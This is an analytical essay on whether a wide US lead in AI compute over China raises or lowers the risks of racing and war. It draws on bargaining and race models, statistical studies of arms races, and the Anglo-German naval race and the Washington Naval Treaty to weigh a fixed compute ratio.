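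In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while the leader in this model takes no risk at the same gap. The main reason is that cutting corners adds less speed here. By dropping every precaution, a laggard can gain a full point in the older model, which easily closes a gap of 0.3, but only 0.15 in this one. Whether a compute lead allows its owner to be careful thus depends on how much faster a reckless laboratory can go, and a shortage of chips would limit that speed.

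A state that "pauses" in this model keeps developing AI with full precautions and can still win, so the term is misleading. At a gap of 0.3, the leader wins 82 per cent of the time even when it pauses and its rival races. A real moratorium would let the lead shrink, so the model understates the disadvantage of restraint. The model also has only one round, so the laggard can't catch up over time and the leader can't change its decision. Neither state can attack the other, although a lagging power that expects to lose everything would surely consider it.

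### Adding the option to attack

Since the mid-1990s, formal work on war has started from the puzzle of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. James Fearon set out the puzzle in 1995, as Powell recounts in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The weaker would win a war with probability 0.4, and war would cost each side 0.1. The weaker state should accept any share above 0.3, and the stronger should concede anything up to 0.5, so any share between the two leaves both better off than fighting. Bargaining can still fail if the states have private information, such as different beliefs about who would win, or if they cannot trust a settlement to last.

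A growing compute gap creates the second difficulty, the commitment problem. A simple case captures the 2006 argument of Powell. The disputed thing yields a benefit of 1 in every period, and four quantities matter:

- p₁ is the lagging power's chance of winning a war now.
- p₂ is its chance from the next period onwards.
- c is the cost of war to it in each period.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period relative to this one.

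If the lagging power attacks now, it can expect p₁ − c in every period. If it waits, the most that the leader can give it in this period is everything, which is worth 1. After that the leader has to offer only p₂ − c, since the lagging power could get no more by fighting. Comparing the two streams of benefits, the lagging power attacks if

p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

The table works this out for δ = 0.9, adding up all present and future benefits.

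| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking | Best value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, then 0.30 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | attack |
| 0.40, then 0.35 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.25 | peace |
| 0.10, then 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | peace |
| 0.40, then 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | indifferent |

The direction in which power is moving matters more than the size of the gap. The weakest state, with a steady 10 per cent chance of winning a war, keeps the peace, while a state that expects its chance to fall from 40 to 30 per cent attacks. If the lagging power's chance were instead going to rise from 30 to 40 per cent, it would wait, and the leader would attack because its own chance would fall from 70 to 60 per cent. The speed of the shift also matters. There would be no war if the fall from 40 to 30 per cent took two periods, passing through 35 per cent.

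Size still matters somewhat, because a state with almost no chance of winning has nothing to gain from fighting early. But p₁ is the chance that an attack achieves its aim, not a state's share of the world's compute. A country with a sixth of its rival's chips might have a good chance of wrecking a few large data centres this year and a poor chance next year, once the rival has dispersed or protected them.

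The lagging power's decision to attack also depends heavily on the cost of war, c. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, it gains nothing by attacking once c reaches 0.4, and the cost of a nuclear exchange would be far higher. The model therefore makes a preventive attack on a nuclear power plausible only if the attacker expects the fighting to stay limited. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a government might well expect the fighting to stay limited after a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories.

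One view is that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals fail to grasp what is at stake, can't detect the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. The last exception applies only to a close race, so a wide compute lead removes it.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that rising states have every reason to wait in Fearon's and Powell's models, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising.

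Bargaining fails in Powell's model because the leader can't concede enough today to make up for what it will take tomorrow. A deal would have to keep compensating the laggard over time. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader keeps sharing other discoveries, with no need for outside enforcement. But when the rewards of dominance are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A plausible explanation is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead sees little reason to share.

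### Whether a shared catastrophe deters

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of games between the US and China in which attacks and sabotage make cooperation harder. In the simplest game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes add to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

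Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared risks won't help. Two states are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, and each has to decide when to deploy it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces benefits worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

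- for the state that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

A state will deploy as soon as going first is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so this condition reduces to V > I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because there both states rush to deploy even though each expects deployment to be harmful on balance.

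With I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 10, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 26.25. A greater danger therefore doesn't slow anyone down, but more of the deployments that happen are irrational.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race. Suppose each government thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D = 10, beating the rival is then worth an extra 1 in avoided risk. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so each state would deploy however small the prize.

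Sharing the benefits has the opposite effect. In the original example, promising the follower 40 per cent of them would raise the threshold for deployment from 1.25 to 6.25, the level at which the two states together would expect to break even.

Tan's model assumes equally capable states, so the paper discusses the effects of a gap only informally. A leader that can verify that its rival is years away may ignore the pressure to race and wait until deployment is worth the risk. A laggard that learns the leader is almost finished may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. This matches the pattern in *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?*

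Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a shared catastrophe can deter. Each of two equal states either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost. Let x be the chance that a state at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. Both states are certain to accelerate if

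(0.5 − x) × (first mover's payoff − second mover's payoff) > shared cost

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the shared cost is larger, each state prefers the baseline pace as long as it expects the other to keep to it, and the remaining problem is trust. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and x at 0.18, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a shared cost of 0.32. This is the same tipping point as C = 1.59 in the parity case of *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?*, so the two models give the same result when they use the same numbers.

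Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until somebody builds AGI, with each state earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier while AGI seems far off, because the ordinary returns count for more. If the race for AGI favours accelerating and the chance of AGI arriving in each round rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the ordinary returns have to favour caution nine times as strongly to keep both states at the baseline pace.

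The models disagree about deterrence because they differ on what happens if one state holds back alone. Tan assumes that the other deploys immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe, so holding back achieves nothing. For Abraham and colleagues, restraint lowers the risk only if both states hold back. In *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses alone at parity lowers the risk from 15 to 12 per cent, because the careful side sometimes wins. Its own chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, so it will pause alone only if C is at least 8.86.

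When there is a gap, restraint by the leading power reduces risk much more than restraint by the lagging one. At Δ = 0.3, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 2.7 per cent if the leading power alone pauses, but only to 14.8 per cent if the lagging power alone does. Tan's claim that restraint is pointless is therefore nearly true for the lagging power but badly wrong for the leading one.

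## What statistics on past arms races and power gaps show

Formal models show how a power gap would affect governments that behave as assumed. Historical data provide a rough check by showing whether states that armed against each other, or expected to lose ground, fought more often. Most of the evidence comes from lists of disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened or used military force against another. Researchers compare the disputes that became wars with the much larger number that did not.

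### Do arms races end in war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to each side's military spending, took the rate of growth before the dispute, and multiplied the two rates. The product is meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly, and Wallace counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

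Critics doubted numbers this extreme. Wallace had not published the scores behind his index, so nobody could reproduce them. Multiplying two states' growth rates can also make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 60 per cent a year and its rival's by 2 per cent, the pair scores 120, but if both states' spending grows by 10 per cent, the pair scores only 100. Wallace also split each world war into separate wars between pairs of major powers, so the war of Britain, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary could enter the table six times.

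In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Diehl retested whether arms races make disputes more likely to become wars, using a different index and coding and 86 disputes from 1816 to 1970. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 per cent), against 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 30 per cent of the time. But 12 disputes are too few to show that arms races are harmless, since the true rate of escalation after a build-up could plausibly be from about 5 to 57 per cent.

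Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of an arms race on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every test, and dropping the pairs of disputing states from the world wars made little difference. The table includes one of her tests, which applies Diehl's measure to a larger set of major-power disputes.

| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
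|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, one test | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample found almost the same rate of war after an arms race. Sample's larger set makes chance a much less likely explanation for the link between arms races and war, although disputes that became part of the same world war are not independent evidence. She also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. Her conclusion is therefore the better supported one, but the effect is far smaller than Wallace thought. In her test, about a quarter of disputes after an arms race became wars, roughly three times the rate for other disputes.

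### Hostility as the common cause

States often arm because they expect to fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be direct if new weapons made a state more willing to attack. It would be indirect if they strengthened hardliners, who then refused to compromise in the next crisis. It would be spurious if something else, such as a quarrel over territory, caused both the arming and the war, and the arming itself did not make war more likely.

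Hostility alone could produce Sample's figures. Suppose bitter enemies go to war in 30 per cent of their disputes and milder rivals in 5 per cent, whether or not they have been arming. If bitter enemies account for 85 per cent of the disputes that follow arms races and 13 per cent of the rest, then 26 per cent of the disputes that follow arms races end in war, compared with 8 per cent of the others. But for this to happen, hostility would have to predict very closely which states race, so it probably explains only part of the link between arms races and war.

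Wallace concluded that arms races are at the very least an early warning of escalation. They could be a warning even if the weapons themselves don't cause escalation, but in that case his finding would be a poor argument for arms control. If hostility drives both chip purchases and the risk of war, a cap on compute would remove the warning without reducing the risk.

### Races in numbers and races in quality

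The kind of race may matter too. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, listed 13 races since 1840. He thought that races in quantity, where each side builds more of the same weapons, were more likely to end in war than races in quality, where each side replaces its weapons with better ones.

An arms race in numbers burdens society more than a race in quality. It takes a growing share of money and manpower, so governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, until continuing the race seems worse than risking war. A race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones and involves scientists more than the general public. British naval spending, for example, fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships.

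The other reason concerns the balance of power. Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon, in which a state that falls well behind almost never catches up and may attack before it drops out. He compared a race in quality to a series of sprints, because every new weapon gives both sides a fresh start. Rival laboratories also tend to solve the same problem at about the same time. The Soviet hydrogen bomb, for example, came ten months after the American one. Innovation therefore makes rivals more equal, which Huntington expected to reduce the risk of war.

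The historical record fits Huntington's theory but is thin. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 with notes on how each race had gone. By its classification, four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the seven that had a qualitative element. However, four of those five wars were parts of the Second World War and the fifth was the First World War, so the pattern is based on only two conflicts. The Federation also pointed out that the races that ended in war had lasted about 5 years on average, and those that petered out about 20, in line with Huntington's view that the danger is greatest early. But war cuts a race short, which could explain some of that difference.

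AI is a quantitative race in compute and a qualitative race in models. The American lead in compute is large and slow to change, while leads in models have lasted only months, much as Huntington would have predicted. But AI fits his account of qualitative races badly in two ways. Better models have so far needed much more compute, so innovation has raised spending instead of holding it down. And if recursive self-improvement works, the winner of one round will start the next one ahead.

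### Are equals or unequals more likely to fight?

Huntington's hope that equality brings peace comes from balance-of-power thinking, which holds that two equal states won't attack each other because neither can expect an easy victory. Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958 and tested with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), instead holds that parity makes war more likely. On this theory, a dominant state is content with the international order and has no need to fight, while much weaker states may resent the order but cannot challenge it. The danger of war comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Parity also makes it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win, which is one reason bargaining fails.

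Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, tested seven suspected causes of war on every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. When he considered them together, six conditions marked out the pairs most likely to fight, from the most important to the least:

- they were neighbours;
- they were not allies;
- neither had an advanced economy;
- neither was a democracy;
- neither was overwhelmingly stronger than the other;
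- at least one was a major power.

A very wide power gap was associated with peace, but it mattered less than geography, alliances, wealth and type of government. Bremer dropped one cause from the list, heavy militarisation, which was the closest to an arms race. Similarly, great-power wars between 1648 and 1815 were most likely when a challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant state.

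These results favour the view that a wide gap calms a rivalry, with two reservations. First, peace between unequal states may mean only that the weaker one gives way, not that it feels safe. Second, overwhelming preponderance refers to a country's power as a whole. The United States has about six times as much compute as China, but the two are much closer in population, industry and armed forces, and both have nuclear weapons. A lead in chips would count as preponderance only if AI came to outweigh all other sources of power.

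Some unequal balances have also lasted a long time. Huntington noted that France was content with a navy about two-thirds the size of Britain's from the mid-eighteenth century to the 1840s. He argued that war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other, which is close to what power transition theory predicts. His argument, power transition theory and Powell's model all suggest that a steady gap is safer than a closing one.

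### Do expected shifts in power cause wars?

Preventive wars like those in Powell's model are a minority. About 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 were preventive or pre-emptive. In the rest, the attacker mainly wanted to change the status quo.

*Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) measured the motive to fight before an expected decline and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect. Counting wars alone does not show whether expected decline makes war more likely, because many states expect to decline and do nothing about it.

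Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached a different result by measuring expected changes in power. Observed changes are a poor guide to what leaders feared, because leaders didn't foresee some of them and also feared changes that never happened. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a later war. The more a state's expected chance of winning rose, the more likely the other state was to start a war now. This is a fairer test because the theory is about expectations, although a forecast made by researchers decades later may not match what leaders believed at the time.

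Part of the disagreement may also come from treating all shifts in power alike. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that a limited shift provokes an attack mainly when it would carry the rival across a threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons. On this view, a rise in the American lead from 6:1 to 7:1 should worry Beijing much less than the prospect of a single system that could find China's submarines. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), which extends the bargaining model to any number of periods, shows that a gradual but persistent decline can also lead to war, sometimes after a delay.

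The type of government might also matter. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. If that still held, a shrinking American lead would be less dangerous than a growing one, because the declining state, which has the motive to attack, would be a democracy. But many scholars regard the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war, though it was against a much weaker state without nuclear weapons.

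### What these samples cannot settle

There are far fewer relevant cases than disputes. Diehl's 86 disputes include only 13 wars. Bremer's data cover a century and a half, but more than one state had nuclear weapons for only the last 16 years of that period. Huntington's list contains a single nuclear race, which ended without a war between the two rivals. That is encouraging, but one case cannot show whether nuclear deterrence would hold during a rapid shift in AI.

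A shift in power caused by AI may have few precedents. *An Economic Theory of War* describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as "exceedingly rare", so we could learn little about them even from a perfect analysis of the past. Historical averages are a reasonable starting point if AI changes the balance of power gradually, but not if recursive self-improvement changes it within a year or two.

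Wallace's index used military spending, so it would miss almost all of today's compute build-up, which is privately funded. A stock of chips is more like industrial capacity than a stock of weapons, so research on power gaps is a better guide to compute than research on arms races.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

Huntington counted a build-up as an arms race only if each side was reacting to the other. He excluded the growth of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it apparently had nothing to do with what any other power was doing.

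By that standard, much of the growth in compute is not an arms race. American companies buy chips to serve customers and to beat one another, and would probably buy nearly as many if China stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, describing the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if the government fears falling behind.

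The reply is that a race needs only two governments that believe in it, and the US government already talks as if it does. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may not be racing now but warn that it may feel compelled to start if this way of thinking takes hold. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, since a race could plausibly develop in the next few years even if the term describes the past few poorly.

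The choice of term matters more for the figures from Wallace, Diehl and Sample, which do not apply if the two countries are not reacting to each other. It matters less for Bell and Johnson's result, which might still apply, because a Chinese government that feared American AI would have much the same reason to act whether the chips behind it were meant to defeat China or to sell subscriptions.

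## Naval races: Germany outbuilt and Japan held to a ratio

The rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 fits Huntington's definition of an arms race better than AI competition does, because by 1909 each government was building battleships with the other's fleet in mind. Germany, the lagging power, tried to narrow the gap and failed. In 1922 Japan, facing an even richer rival in the United States, signed a treaty that held its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American one. Germany's reasons for refusing an inferior share and Japan's reasons for accepting one bear on whether any lagging power would accept a fixed share of compute.

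### Tirpitz's risk fleet

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 were meant to raise its battle fleet from a third to two-thirds of the strength of Britain's. In a draft memo, *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), the Imperial Naval Office conceded that Germany could never match Britain's overseas bases and cruisers, so it could not threaten British trade. But it argued that a strong battle fleet in the North Sea might make war too risky for Britain, which could win the battle and still lose so many ships that France or Russia could then defeat it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the office, hoped this risk would also make Britain treat Germany as an equal.

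The plan depended on the gap between the two fleets closing. The memo predicted that the British fleet would grow more slowly than Germany's because Britain had more old ships to replace by 1920. It also predicted that Britain would struggle to recruit sailors. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones. He believed Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many.

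A rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 gives a rough idea of the risk. If all ships are equally good and each can fire at any enemy, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. A fleet of 90 that fights 60 to the finish would have √(90² − 60²), or about 67, ships left, a loss of about a quarter. Such a loss would have been dangerous for Britain while France and Russia were hostile. But the risk fleet lost most of its purpose before Germany finished building it, because Britain settled its main quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Japan destroyed much of the Russian navy in between.

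### The Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten heavy guns and made older battleships nearly obsolete. Britain had far more of these older ships than Germany, so the new design reduced its lead. In *England and the German Fleet* (1920), Tirpitz claimed that the British had thought Germany could not follow, because such large ships would not fit through its canal to the North Sea. Germany enlarged the canal and built the ships.

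The History Learning Site counts battleships of the new type by year, and its dates match the ships' launches. It leaves out battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

| | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 | 1914 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 29 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 17 |

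By the end of 1909 Britain led Germany by only eight dreadnought battleships to seven. This was the fresh start Huntington described, but it did not last, as Britain launched 21 more over the next five years and Germany 10.

A false alarm contributed to the British surge. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four, and many in Britain suspected it was secretly building even faster. One report of an extra battleship came from a shipyard's request to start work early to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The British government had planned to order four battleships in 1909, with four more if necessary, and it ordered all eight. Britain was ahead but sped up because it overestimated its rival, as the United States did in the late 1950s over the supposed Soviet missile lead.

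Britain also had more money. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) recounts that Britain raised taxes to pay for the ships, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. The German government struggled to get new taxes through parliament. During the most intense years of the race, Germany's naval budget nearly doubled while Britain's rose by just over 40 per cent, according to Maurer (2014). Britain also kept making its ships larger and better armed, which made the race more expensive. Germany had to maintain Europe's strongest army as well, and from 1912 it prioritised the army over the navy because Russia was rearming. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

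Some historians doubt that Britain was reacting mainly to Germany, arguing that its admirals worried more about French and Russian cruisers and used the German fleet to extract money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and stationed them all facing Germany. Bönker dates Britain's shift in focus to Germany after 1906, which reconciles much of the evidence. Britain did not clearly join the race until several years after Germany had started it.

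### Why losing did not lead to a deal

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore an agreement. Britain wanted Germany to accept British naval superiority and cut or delay its planned naval increases. In return, Britain offered help with German colonial ambitions and a mutual promise not to join in aggression. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted each country to promise neutrality if the other became entangled in a war. Haldane objected that this could stop Britain from helping France if Germany attacked and seized the Channel ports.

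Because Germany was losing the naval race, it had little to offer Britain in exchange for a promise of neutrality. Britain could keep its superiority by building more ships, whereas promising neutrality might have meant losing France. Britain would also have had years to respond to a broken shipbuilding agreement before the new ships were ready, but if it kept a promise of neutrality, Germany might have defeated France within weeks.

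Bethmann Hollweg could not deliver much either, because Tirpitz could block concessions and offered little more than a one-year delay in starting the first extra ship. Kaiser Wilhelm II took the British approach as a sign that his fleet had frightened London, which gave him a reason to keep building. When British officials read the draft navy law that Haldane brought home, they found large increases in submarines, small ships and crews that they had not known about.

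The following month Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany cancelled the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel five. He also spoke of keeping a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, or 62.5 per cent for Germany. His aim was not reassuring, as he wrote privately that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". Germany refused. The Kaiser said that such a holiday was possible only between allies, and Maurer adds that Tirpitz feared it would encourage opponents of the fleet in parliament and put shipyard workers out of a job. By 1914 Germany's ratio was only 58 per cent, counting ships under construction.

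Bönker argues that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but left Britain and Germany hostile and suspicious. In his view, Germany's defeat in the race added to its elites' panic about losing their place as a world power, and this panic made the gambles of July 1914 possible. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) traces Bethmann Hollweg's "calculated risk" to fear of growing Russian power and closer cooperation between Britain and France. The shift in power that mattered most was therefore on land. Losing the naval race did not drive Germany to attack Britain, but its attempt to compete had pushed Britain towards Germany's enemies.

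Britain also had a motive for preventive attack while its lead was shrinking. Many Germans feared a repeat of 1807, when the British navy attacked Copenhagen in peacetime and took the Danish fleet. Tirpitz later claimed that Britain had been close to such an attack in 1904 and 1905, although he had an obvious interest in justifying his own programme. Britain instead protected its lead by outbuilding Germany. The simplest models of preventive attack leave out this option, which is safer than war for a leading power with spare capacity.

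The comparison with compute is weakest on the size of the gap. Tirpitz faced a British lead of three to one and hoped to reduce it to three to two. China faces a lead of about six to one in compute, and chips have no equivalent of a naval battle to determine what a smaller stock is worth. Government orders for weapons also drove the naval race, whereas private demand drives most chip purchases.

### Japan accepts three-fifths

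After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes. Delegates from the main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit them. At the time Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the United States but only 18 per cent of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The Americans could easily have made the gap in ships much wider if they had chosen to spend the money.

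Japan's two leading naval delegates disagreed about how to respond to America's industrial advantage. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the delegation, thought Japan could not afford the race and that a treaty would at least restrain the Americans. Katō Kanji, his chief naval aide, thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted Japan to prepare as fully as possible, because American industry could build almost without limit.

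Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegation a telegram allowing it to accept 60 per cent if pressed. A small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley intercepted the telegram and decoded it by 2 December. According to the US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then only had to keep pressing. Japan gave way about a week later.

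The codebreakers probably affected the terms of the deal more than whether there was one, since Tokyo had already decided it wanted to avoid a clash. The difference between 70 and 60 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half times the largest ship the treaty allowed. Lanchester's rule may explain why naval officers cared so much about ten percentage points.

| Weaker fleet | Share of the stronger fleet | Stronger fleet's losses in a fight to the finish |
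|---|---|---|
| Germany: Tirpitz's goal | 67% | 25% |
| Germany: Churchill's ratio of 1912 | 62.5% | 22% |
| Germany: actual, August 1914 | 58% | 18% |
| Japan: its demand in 1921 | 70% | 29% |
| Japan: the treaty | 60% | 20% |

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. All five abandoned their existing building programmes, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

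The negotiators also bargained over particular ships. Japan wanted to keep the nearly new battleship Mutsu and was allowed to. To preserve the ratio, the Americans completed two more battleships of their own and the British got permission to build two, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

Geography made the smaller share easier for Japan to accept. The American navy had two oceans to cover, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty also banned new fortifications and naval bases across much of that region, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific and fight far from a well-equipped base. Japan gave up on equality in numbers but became the strongest naval power in its own waters.

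### From success to withdrawal

The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but competition moved to types of ship it did not limit. All the main navies built cruisers just below the size where the limits began. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines and postponed replacement battleships until after 1936. It allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers found this humiliating.

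In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equal limits for the largest navies, failed to get them, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed that year, bound the United States, Britain and France but not Japan.

One explanation is domestic politics. Officers who hated the ratio forced its defenders out of senior posts in 1933 and 1934, when civilian politicians were losing control of the armed forces. Another is that Japan's position was about to get worse. Congress had not funded all the ships the treaties allowed, so Japan's actual share was often larger than its official one. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the limits, which would have reduced Japan to the share it had agreed to.

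A change in Japan's aims explains more. The treaty had made an attack on Japan difficult, which suited a government content with the existing order in Asia. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan needed a fleet that could keep the United States from interfering with its expansion in China. A three-fifths ratio might be enough to defend the home islands but not to protect a growing empire. The change in aims also helps explain why the treaty's opponents prevailed in the 1930s after losing in 1922. The explanations are hard to separate, however, because many who wanted expansion also resented the ratio.

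The economic case for the treaty still held. Japan planned to make up for its smaller numbers with battleships of more than 60,000 tons, which it hoped the Americans would not match because their ships had to fit through the Panama Canal. Like Tirpitz, its planners were betting that some constraint would stop a richer rival from responding. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70 per cent. The prospect of falling so far behind was one of the pressures on Japan when it decided to go to war in 1941.

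### Would a fixed share work for compute?

Japan accepted a smaller share when it expected to do worse without a deal, each side could count the other's ships, and the terms left it secure at home. In 1912 Germany could also count British ships, but Tirpitz would not accept that the race was lost, and a limit on battleships would not have reduced the threat of a land war with France and Russia. By 1934 Japan could still have expected to do worse in an open race, but it now wanted more than security at home.

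Rhodium projects that the American lead in compute will widen to seven to one in 2027, which gives China a reason to settle early. But if China's leaders expect domestic chip production to surge around 2030, they might prefer to wait or to sign only a short agreement. The United States also has less reason to stop than it had in 1922. The treaty signed that year let Japan keep roughly its existing share of ships, more than three times its share of GDP, partly because American voters did not want to pay for the fleet their country could afford. Companies, by contrast, buy chips because they expect to profit from them. Any ratio for compute would also have to start from a far wider gap than 5:3.

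Chips are much harder to count than battleships. Japan's allowance came to 9 battleships of the maximum size, 35,000 tons, and America's to 15. Each took years to build, so a cheat would have had trouble hiding one. Estimates of the compute smuggled into China, by contrast, range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could count large data centres more easily, but they would miss chips spread across many small sites.

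Chips also become outdated faster than battleships did. Tirpitz first planned to replace battleships after 25 years and later after 20, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, while the best chips fall behind within a few years. A cap on the number of chips would let the leading power keep replacing old ones with better ones, so the compute gap could widen even if both sides obeyed. A cap in H100-equivalents would reduce this problem, as the 35,000-ton limit did for battleships, but the two sides would have to agree on which measure of performance to use. Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so the choice would affect each side's share. The world's stock of AI compute is also on course to double this year, so even a brief delay in detecting a violation could matter a great deal.

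Remote access to chips creates a loophole in compute limits that barely existed for battleships. The Washington treaty banned its members from giving or selling warships to other navies, and battleships could not be operated remotely. A limit based on ownership would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while a limit based on use would require cloud companies to share customer records. China would also have reason to discount rented chips when judging whether its share was fair, since it could lose access to them in a crisis.

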